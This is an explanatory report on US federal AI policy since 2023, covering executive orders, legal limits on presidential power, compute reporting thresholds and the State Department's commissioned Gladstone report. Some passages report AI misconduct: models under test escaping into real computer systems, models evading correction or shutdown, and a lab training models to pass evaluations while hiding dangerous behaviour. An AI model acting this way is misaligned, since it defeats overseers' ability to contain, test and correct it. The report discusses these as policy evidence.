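# US federal AI policy since 2023: executive action and how national security agencies assess frontier AI risk

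## What a president can do about AI without Congress, and which agencies are involved

Since October 2023, presidents and the agencies they direct have made most US federal policy on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and Congress has made very little. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both signed orders on AI, sent instructions to the security agencies and made agreements with AI companies. Both administrations wanted to learn what the newest models could do, but neither had a statute written for that purpose.

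A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Developers train such a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over text and other data. Some rules use that number, called training compute, as a proxy for capability. The trained model is a very large set of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. A government therefore has its best chance to act before the weights leave the developer's control.

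### The harms that security agencies look for

The most immediate concern is cyberattacks. A model may find flaws in software, write the code that exploits them, or carry out an intrusion with little human help. The second concern is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where a model might supply expertise that most would-be makers lack. The third is loss of human control, in which an AI system pursues goals its operators did not choose and evades their attempts to correct it or shut it down.

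Agencies and companies test for these dangers before release, a process called pre-deployment evaluation. Much of it is red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. For instance, they may look for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. Some harms are much easier to test for than others. To test hacking ability, evaluators can see whether a model breaks into a practice network. A comparable experiment isn't possible for nuclear weapons, so evaluators rely on questions and partial tasks, and the people qualified to grade the answers often need security clearances. Evidence about loss of control is even harder to interpret, because a model may behave differently in tests than in use.

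Federal attention has shifted toward the first of these harms. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, creates a category of "covered frontier model" based only on cyber capability, so a model with ordinary hacking skills and exceptional knowledge of nerve agents would not be covered.

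### The legal instruments, from strongest to weakest

A statute has the most force. Congress can use one to impose new duties on private companies, fund an agency, set penalties and override state law on the same matter (preemption). A licensing regime that barred companies from releasing a model without government approval would almost certainly need a statute.

Agencies can also issue regulations, which bind companies as law, under powers that Congress has delegated to them. They usually publish a draft and invite comments first. The Commerce Department's controls on exports of advanced AI chips are regulations, but Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual comment procedure.

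An executive order is a published presidential instruction to federal agencies. It binds the agencies, but it can bind anyone else only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that authority. A national security memorandum has much the same legal force, but it is directed at defence, intelligence and related agencies, and the president can keep part of it classified. Since 2025 the White House has called these memoranda National Security Presidential Memoranda (NSPMs).

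Voluntary agreements have the least force, since a company can decline to sign or can withdraw. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to share major new models with NIST, the government's standards institute, before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for publishing the test results. Companies may still feel pressure to cooperate, because the same government buys AI services and controls exports.

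### What an order can and cannot do

Executive Order 14409, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is a good example of how a president can act on AI without Congress. It cites "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as its authority but names no particular statute. Most of the order instructs officials. It gives the cybersecurity agency 30 days to issue directives for civilian government networks, and it directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That instruction relies on existing criminal laws, because a president can set priorities for prosecutors but cannot create new crimes.

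Executive orders can also set the terms on which the government buys AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order against what the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls "woke AI in the Federal government". Such an order reaches companies through their federal contracts, so a developer with no federal customers can ignore it. The remaining route is to use a power Congress has already delegated. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report to the government.

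The 2026 order shows the limits of acting without Congress. Its section on frontier models says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Companies may give the government early access, but the order sets no penalty for refusing. Money is another constraint, since only Congress can appropriate it. The order is "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget. The Treasury would have to run it on money Congress had provided for other work.

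Orders are also easy to undo. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the main AI order of his presidency, on October 30, 2023. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Programs related to an order can survive its revocation, however. The testing institute that the Commerce Department announced the same week as Biden's order still operates under another name.

A president can tell federal agencies what terms to use but cannot change the definition of AI in the United States Code. An order of September 29, 2026 tells agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the change covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. The order uses the existing statutory definition and gives the president's science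 adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress to consider.

### Youngstown and the three categories of presidential power

The leading case on how far a president can act without Congress arose during the Korean War, when the steelworkers' union announced a strike and President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take control of the mills. Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains that he could instead have ordered the strikers back to work for eighty days under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947, which Congress had passed over his veto. The mill owners sued, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman because, according to the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him authority to seize the mills.

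Lawyers now cite the case mostly for a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who had earlier served as Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. Undefined presidential powers, wrote Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers for the country". He proposed a test that turns on what Congress has done, and Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* sets out its three categories in plain terms. Here they are with an AI example for each:

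- The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. Controls on the export of advanced AI chips belong here, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive broad authority over sensitive technology.
- Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". The classified benchmarking of new models under Executive Order 14409 arguably sits here. It is on fairly safe ground because it compels no company to take part. A president who made the same testing compulsory, with no statute to cite, would be much closer to Truman's position.
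- Presidential power is weakest when the president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. An order declaring state AI laws void would risk landing here. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and challengers would cite that vote as a refusal.

One vote in one chamber is weak evidence of what Congress wants. Still, the majority in *Youngstown* gave weight to the similar fact that Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power when it wrote the Taft–Hartley Act. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws, President Trump directed the Attorney General to challenge the laws in court and did not try to void them himself.

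### The major questions doctrine and the tariff ruling

Even when a president cites a statute, a court may rule that it does not authorise the action. Under the major questions doctrine, the executive cannot rely on vague language to claim a power of vast economic and political significance, and must show that Congress clearly granted it. For example, a president might claim that the Defense Production Act or an emergency law allows the government to license every new frontier model. Those laws do not mention AI models, so a challenger would argue that Congress would have said so plainly if it had meant to give the executive control over an entire industry's products.

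In its most recent ruling on the reach of delegated emergency powers, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (February 20, 2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 does not authorise tariffs. The law lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports, among other things. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the law to impose duties, including one of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

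The six justices agreed on the result but not on the reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts, with Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, applied the major questions doctrine and said it covers emergency statutes and cases involving foreign affairs. Justices Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the doctrine was unnecessary because an ordinary reading of IEEPA gave the same answer. Congress listed many powers in the statute, but not the power to tax. Only three justices therefore supported the part of the opinion that someone challenging an AI order would most want to cite.

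Commentators differ on how much of the doctrine is left. The Regulatory Review argues that it now looks more tenuous. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, reads the case as confirming a narrower rule, under which high stakes alone are not enough and the executive must claim a power that is both transformative and unprecedented. Licensing all frontier models under an old statute would probably trigger the doctrine even under that narrower rule. The government's one good reply would be that the Roberts opinion relied heavily on Congress's control of taxation, and a licensing rule need not raise revenue.

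IEEPA leaves a president some room to act on AI. It expressly allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Barring a hostile government from buying a model's weights would resemble ordinary sanctions, but stopping a California company from releasing a model to American customers would be much harder to fit within the statute, because the threat must come largely from abroad. That would be true however the major questions doctrine develops.

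### The agencies

Responsibility for frontier AI is spread across at least eight parts of the executive branch.

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, develops technical standards and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers and cannot compel access.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce, administers export controls on sensitive technology and can require a company to obtain a licence before sending it abroad.
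- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the nuclear stockpile, so its staff can judge whether a model's answer about weapon design is correct.
- The Department of Homeland Security includes the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure.
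- The Director of National Intelligence heads the intelligence community and coordinates its assessments of foreign threats.
- The Treasury Department, which watches over the security of the financial system, leads the clearinghouse for software flaws.
- The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy among the agencies.

The Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, as a secondary title under another executive order.

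Different agencies hold the technical knowledge and the legal power. CAISI was built to test models but cannot require companies to provide them. BIS can block exports, but it is a licensing office with no weapons laboratory of its own. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director makes the key decision about which models qualify as covered frontier models, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. NIST has only a consulting role in designing the scheme, and the section on frontier models does not mention the Energy Department or the Director of National Intelligence by name. That makes sense for an order about hacking, but it leaves the government's nuclear weapons experts with no assigned part in the main review of new models. NSPM-11, which the president signed three days later, does give both Energy and the Director of National Intelligence a role, working with industry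 on the security of data centres and advanced AI technologies.

### Main federal actions, October 2023 to October 2026

Several of the later entries come from the administration's own lists, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) and on the website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. The September 2026 accord and the "super intelligence" order came out on the same day. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president spoke that day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

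| Date | Action | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with a reporting rule for the largest models | Executive order |
| November 2023 | Commerce announces the US AI Safety Institute at NIST | Agency decision |
| March 2024 | A report on catastrophic AI risk, which the State Department commissioned, becomes public | Commissioned report |
| August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI agree to share new models with the institute | Voluntary agreement |
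| October 24, 2024 | Biden signs a memorandum on AI and national security | National security memorandum |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Executive order |
| June 2025 | Commerce renames the institute CAISI | Agency decision |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | Policy plan |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Executive order |
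| February 20, 2026 | The Supreme Court rules that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs | Court ruling |
| February–March 2026 | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk, shutting it out of certain contracts | Procurement designation |
| March 2026 | The White House proposes a national legislative framework for AI | Proposal to Congress |
| May 2026 | The Pentagon announces agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks | Agreements with suppliers |
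| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409, with voluntary review of new models | Executive order |
| June 5, 2026 | Trump signs NSPM-11 on AI in national security | National security memorandum |
| June 2026 | Commerce sends Anthropic an export-control letter about a frontier model | "Is informed" letter |
| September 29, 2026 | Trump signs the "super intelligence" order and unveils an accord with six company leaders | Executive order; voluntary agreement |
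| October 4, 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence | Task force |

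## The 2023 executive order and its reporting rule for large models

Most of Executive Order 14110 assigned work to federal agencies, but Section 4.2 required private companies to tell the Commerce Department if they were training an exceptionally large AI model or assembling the computers to do so. President Biden based this requirement on a power to survey industry, which Congress had written into the Defense Production Act with arms production in mind.

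### Who had to report, and what

The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples included helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, automating cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because a jailbreak or some further training can often defeat them.

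Companies had to report their current and planned training, the security around it, who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests based on guidance that NIST would write. Until that guidance existed, they had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

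In that interim period, a company that had run no tests had no results to report. Section 4.2 also did not let the Commerce Department delay a release. A developer could report a test result showing that its model gave real help with a biological weapon, release the model the next day, and still be in full compliance.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each contained, whether or not they trained models themselves. The government could then compare the list of organizations with enough computing power to train large models against the list of those that had reported doing so.

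The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who rented their machines to train a large model that could be useful for malicious hacking. Biden gave a different legal basis for this provision. His message to Congress, printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*, relied on a continuing national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Such emergencies rest on IEEPA, the statute at issue in the 2026 tariff case. Keeping records of foreigners' transactions is much closer to what IEEPA expressly covers than a tariff is, so that ruling probably would not have hurt this provision.

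### The thresholds in numbers

The order used computing power as a stand-in for dangerous abilities, because the reporting duty covered planned training runs and a company cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before training it. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in machines at a single data centre joined by a fast network.

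Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words that a model learns from. The 6 is the rough number of arithmetic operations that training requires per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more.

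At 6 operations per parameter per token, training a model with 400 billion parameters (4 × 10^11) on 40 trillion tokens (4 × 10^13) takes about 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, 4 percent below the threshold. Another two trillion tokens would raise the total to about 1.01 × 10^26 and require the developer to report, although nobody thinks that 5 percent more text makes a safe model dangerous. Any numerical threshold has this flaw, and a developer who wants to avoid paperwork can plan its training to stay below the threshold.

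The total also depends on how operations are counted. Computer chips often do a multiplication and an addition as a single step, and counting that step as one operation would halve the example's total to 4.8 × 10^25. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later drafted a permanent rule under which the step counts as two. The draft also defined training to include later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and developers reward good results. If reinforcement learning added 5 percent to the example's original total, the model would exceed the threshold without any additional text.

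A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum speed, and at 40 percent of it the same job would take about 29 days. A leading AI chip at the time of the order could do roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, so a cluster would have needed around 100,000 chips to reach the 10^20 threshold. However, the order did not specify a precision, and the same chips do about twice as many operations per second when they work with less exact numbers.

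The reporting threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower. A model with 10 billion parameters would cross it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens, and the cluster in the previous example could do that training in 17 minutes. The threshold is lower because a specialised model can become very good at one kind of data with far less computing than a general one, and skill with biological sequences is the skill most likely to matter for designing a pathogen.

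### The legal basis in the Defense Production Act

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion", to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security regularly uses this power to survey manufacturers about staffing, production, supply chains and research. Answering is compulsory, and anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The possibility of prosecution might deter a frontier AI company from refusing, but a fine of that size would not.

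BIS gave the government's reasons for the reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of military aircraft, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, and BIS argued that defence suppliers would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore needs to know how many companies can build these models, whether the models are reliable enough for uses where a mistake could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. BIS said the government also needs to know which dangerous abilities developers have found, so that it can prepare the defence industry for adversaries who use such models to develop weapons.

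The statute's wording helps this case considerably. The Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security as well as military production, and section 705 leaves it to the president to decide what information is necessary. Surveying who can build an important new technology is also close to what BIS already does in other industries.

Critics replied that the order stretched the Act too far. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, stressed that the testing and reporting requirements relied on a Cold War defence law, while concerns about wider social harms, such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses, had driven the order as a whole. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues more broadly that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime measure into a general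 tool of economic intervention by continually widening the meaning of national defence.

The critics' argument is strongest on the red-team results. Industry studies normally examine what companies could supply to the government. Red-team results, such as whether a chatbot might help a terrorist make a pathogen, concern a product's risk to the public, which Congress usually addresses through safety statutes. BIS connected the two by saying that the government might need to invest in defences against the dangers developers reported, but that reasoning would extend section 705 to almost any hazardous product. The rule's duration is also a problem, because a permanent duty to file every three months looks much more like regulation than a single survey, which fits easily within a power to conduct studies.

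While the order was in force, no court ruled on whether section 705 authorized its reporting rule. The government would probably have won on the requirement to report basic facts about models and clusters, because the section's wording is broad and the burden on companies was small. Its case for asking open-ended questions about safety would have been weaker. Section 705 only authorizes the government to collect information, so a president could not use it to order a company to test a model or hold back a release.

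Most of the Act, including section 705, expires unless Congress renews it, and the last long renewal ran to September 30, 2025. Federal agencies have kept using the Act since then. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) reports that President Trump announced up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III, which finances production and shares an expiry clause with section 705. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that the department and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defence. The survey power therefore appears to still be in force, and a president could probably restore reporting by AI developers with another order.

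### The quarterly rule that BIS proposed

On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a compulsory one-off survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. That September it proposed to make the reporting permanent and gave the public until October 11 to comment.

The rule proposed in the Federal Register would have required any American company, and any other person in the United States, to email BIS each quarter if they were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, were acquiring or building a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do either within six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would have covered plans up to October 15. BIS would then have sent detailed questions on the topics in Biden's order, allowing 30 days for answers and seven days for answers to any follow-up questions. A company that stopped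 such work would have had to confirm this each quarter for the next seven quarters.

BIS also adjusted the thresholds:

| What triggers a report | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | BIS proposal (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
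| Computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre, with links over 100 gigabits per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, with links over 300 gigabits per second |

The proposal's requirement for a faster network would have excluded some clusters, but dropping the requirement for a single data centre could have brought in others spread across several sites. The proposal also applied the threshold to a training run, whereas the order had applied it to the whole model. A developer who split the work into several runs might have argued that none of them was large enough to report. BIS would presumably have had to close that gap in a final version.

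The reporting burden was light. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. The Act would have kept their answers confidential. The rule was written for the next generation of models, and BIS acknowledged that the model threshold was higher than the compute used to train "all or virtually all models in use".

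BIS had not finalised the rule when Biden left office, and no final rule has followed.

### Revocation, and what survived

On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda. The Congressional Research Service gives its title as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's 2023 order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of American dominance in AI. The new order also called for the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, but it did not replace the reports that Biden's order had required for large models. The law firm WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI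 Models* (2026) describes Executive Order 14179 as setting out an approach of reducing regulatory burdens and promoting innovation.

The instruction to collect reports lapsed immediately, which removed the main reason for the BIS rule. The plan for cloud companies to report foreign customers' training runs also lost its presidential instruction. But the Commerce Department still had the legal power to survey AI developers, because President Obama had delegated the Act's survey authority to it in a 2012 order that Trump did not revoke. BIS had cited that order alongside Biden's in its proposal. BIS could legally have kept asking developers the same questions, but chose not to.

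The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, also survived, as did work that agencies had already finished. The government still had the answers to the January 2024 survey, and the Department of Homeland Security had delivered the report on AI and CBRN threats that the order required. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the order's figure of 10^26 operations. Pho (2026) recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law after vetoing a broader bill.

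### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before the change of president, the Biden administration used the same training-compute threshold in export controls, a much stronger tool based on a different statute. The controls, issued by BIS and known as the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly limited how many advanced chips companies could send to each country. They also put model weights on the list of controlled technologies for the first time. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for close allies. The control did not apply to weights that a developer had made publicly downloadable.

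This rule rested on the Export Control Reform Act, which lets BIS block a transfer as well as request information about it. The rule covered only what left the country or reached a foreign national, so a developer could have released a model to American customers without a licence, however dangerous the model was.

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule, almost four months into Trump's new term and two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. No developer ever needed a licence for weights under the rule. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) incorrectly states that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office.

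### How well the threshold has held up

The best evidence on the 10^26 threshold comes from Anthropic, one of the companies the rule was meant to cover. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the count includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models used considerably less than the threshold. If Biden's rule had survived with its original threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report those models because of their training compute.

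That is a serious but not total failure for a rule about the most capable models. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the same post, noted that "most" leaves room for exceptions and thought that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful models, had probably exceeded the threshold, though this is a guess. If he is right, the threshold would have covered the models that led the Commerce Department to send Anthropic its export-control letter in June 2026. It would also have covered some of Anthropic's competitors. Our World in Data, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, more than nine times the threshold and the highest estimate for any model.

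The threshold missed capable models because developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today could then be matched next year with about 3.3 × 10^25, and the year after with 1.1 × 10^25. A fixed threshold would miss both later models. Biden's order let the Secretary of Commerce change the threshold. To keep up with the models Kaplan described, BIS would have had to lower it and accept more reports. But BIS seems to have expected to raise it, since its proposal suggested that future updates might limit how many additional companies had to report.

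The same trend weakens the reporting rule for computing clusters. A cluster with a tenth of the reportable capacity could reach 10^26 operations in about 116 days at full speed. The LessWrong post concludes from Anthropic's figures that unmonitored computing may already be enough to train a dangerous model, even though many proposals for international agreements depend on monitoring large concentrations of chips.

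Compute thresholds still have several advantages. A company knows roughly how many operations it will use before it starts training, so the government can require a report while there is still time to ask about security. The number is also hard to dispute once everyone counts the same way, and the threshold spares universities and small firms, which can't afford anything close to 10^26 operations. Most importantly, the threshold in Biden's order determined whom the government would question, not whether a model was dangerous. Including some harmless models does little harm, so the sensible response to Kaplan's figures may be to lower the threshold.

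Better methods also help some companies more than others. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements in training bring little benefit to small runs and much more to large ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Where that pattern holds, a company with little computing power can't catch up just by copying a leader's methods, so compute remains a fair guide to who is at the frontier.

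A developer's total computing might be an even better guide than the computing used for a single model. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A company spending that much is easy to identify even if each of its models stays below the reporting threshold. Much of the money pays for experiments that never become products. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that those experiments account for a large part of the company's faster progress, which supports rules aimed at research computing. Biden's cluster threshold was a crude step in that direction, since it applied to computing clusters regardless of how their owners used them.

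The alternatives also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn much of their skill at science and programming. A compute count under BIS's definition includes that stage. Measuring dangerous abilities directly, as Executive Order 14409 does for hacking, is closer to what the government wants to know, but an agency needs a trained model to test, and by then someone may already have tried to steal the weights.

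## The State Department's commissioned report on catastrophic AI risk

Executive Order 14110 required developers of the largest models to give the government information, but it didn't restrict which models they could train or release. In March 2024, a State Department contractor called Gladstone AI published a plan that went much further. Under the plan, Congress would ban the largest training runs, and developers would need a licence for others near the frontier.

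### Who commissioned the report, and how the authors worked

Gladstone was a four-person company that gave government employees technical briefings on AI. Two of its founders, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, had been briefing officials since 2021. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, many of those officials agreed the risks were significant but said some other team was responsible for them. In late 2021 the brothers found an office that accepted responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already dealt with CBRN threats. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract that November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

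The company delivered 247 pages on February 26, 2024, and published its plan on March 11. A notice on the first page attributes the views to the authors, not to the State Department or the US government. The department did not answer TIME's questions about the report or about what the bureau had decided. The contract therefore shows that officials wanted advice on catastrophic AI risk, but not that they agreed with the advice they got.

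The plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), describes thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, including officials from the US, Britain and Canada, cloud companies, AI safety organizations, security experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI laboratories. CNN reported that the interviewees also included laboratory executives and specialists in weapons of mass destruction (Egan, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*).

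The report quotes laboratory employees without naming them or their companies, and TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* gives several examples. One employee described what the report called a "lax approach to safety", which came from a desire not to slow the work down. Another worried that their laboratory could not contain an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that outperforms people at essentially all important tasks, even though the laboratory expected to build one soon. Technical staff at many laboratories privately thought their security would not withstand a sustained theft attempt by a sophisticated attacker.

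The report is based on testimony, not a survey. The figure of 200 includes officials and outside experts as well as laboratory staff, and the report does not give the number of employees who shared each concern. Readers cannot tell whether the worried employees were typical or just the most eager to talk. Some of them also gave informal estimates, from 4 to 20 percent, of the chance that AI would cause global and irreversible harm during 2024. No such harm occurred, but even someone who said 20 percent expected the year to pass safely, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether the estimates were reasonable.

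Gladstone also had an interest in one of its recommendations. It urged the government to invest heavily in teaching officials about AI, which was the company's business.

### The argument for acting early

The report bases its argument on two kinds of catastrophic risk. The first is weaponization, in which people use AI to design or carry out biological, chemical or cyber attacks, or to control swarms of robots. The second is loss of control. According to the report, systems built with current techniques might be uncontrollable and might treat people as adversaries by default.

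The case for the second risk was mostly theoretical in 2024, but there is now some practical evidence. Within roughly a week of each other in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had escaped and entered real computer systems without permission (Fortune, 2026). Both companies were able to pause some tests and add monitoring, so these incidents fall well short of a system that nobody can contain. But they show that a developer can misjudge how well it has contained a model, which is what Gladstone's anonymous source feared.

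The next premise is that competition weakens safety and security. The first company to build AGI could take most of the profits, so every laboratory has an immediate reason to train larger models and much less reason to pay for precautions that bring in no revenue. Poor security makes both risks worse because a thief could copy a model's weights.

Some later evidence fits this premise. Jacob Coxon, who did research at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, said publicly in September 2026 that the companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covers a Future of Life Institute index in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. They found that protection against existential risk was the weakest category across the industry. But the institute has long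 campaigned for strong action on AI, and four of the nine companies did not answer its questionnaire. The retreat from safety pledges is also only indirect evidence about motives, since a company might drop a pledge because it no longer thinks the precaution is useful.

Harris and colleagues conclude from these premises that the government must act before the evidence is complete. They argue that AI is advancing so fast that rules made through the ordinary policy process could be outdated before they take effect, and that some possible harms are irreversible. Edouard Harris compared the laboratories' approach to Russian roulette, in which surviving one pull of the trigger is no reason to pull it again.

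This conclusion depends heavily on the harm being irreversible. If AI causes a series of growing but repairable harms, the government can learn from the early ones and write better rules. Waiting is a bad strategy only if the first clear evidence might itself be a catastrophe. The roulette comparison assumes that AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it will not persuade someone who doubts this.

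### The five lines of effort

The plan has five parts, called lines of effort. The first is a set of interim safeguards for the next one to three years. The government would create an AI Observatory to track frontier AI development, impose temporary safety rules on developers, and set up a task force to oversee them. It would also tighten controls on the supply chain for advanced AI, for example by granting export licences only for chips containing technology that could reveal whether a buyer was using them in a large training run.

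To prepare agencies for an emergency, the second part calls for working groups, training for officials, contingency plans based on specific scenarios, and an agreed list of warning signs of a serious AI incident.

The third part would fund standards development and safety research, including work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, with methods that would still work on an AGI. The report warned regulators not to rely heavily on evaluations. A developer who knows the questions in advance can train a model to pass, and it is easier to teach a model to hide a dangerous behaviour than to remove the behaviour. TIME reports that a person with direct knowledge of one laboratory told the authors it was gaming its tests this way. Even an honest test cannot prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, though it can show that the model has one.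 The warning still matters because federal policy since 2024 has relied mainly on testing models.

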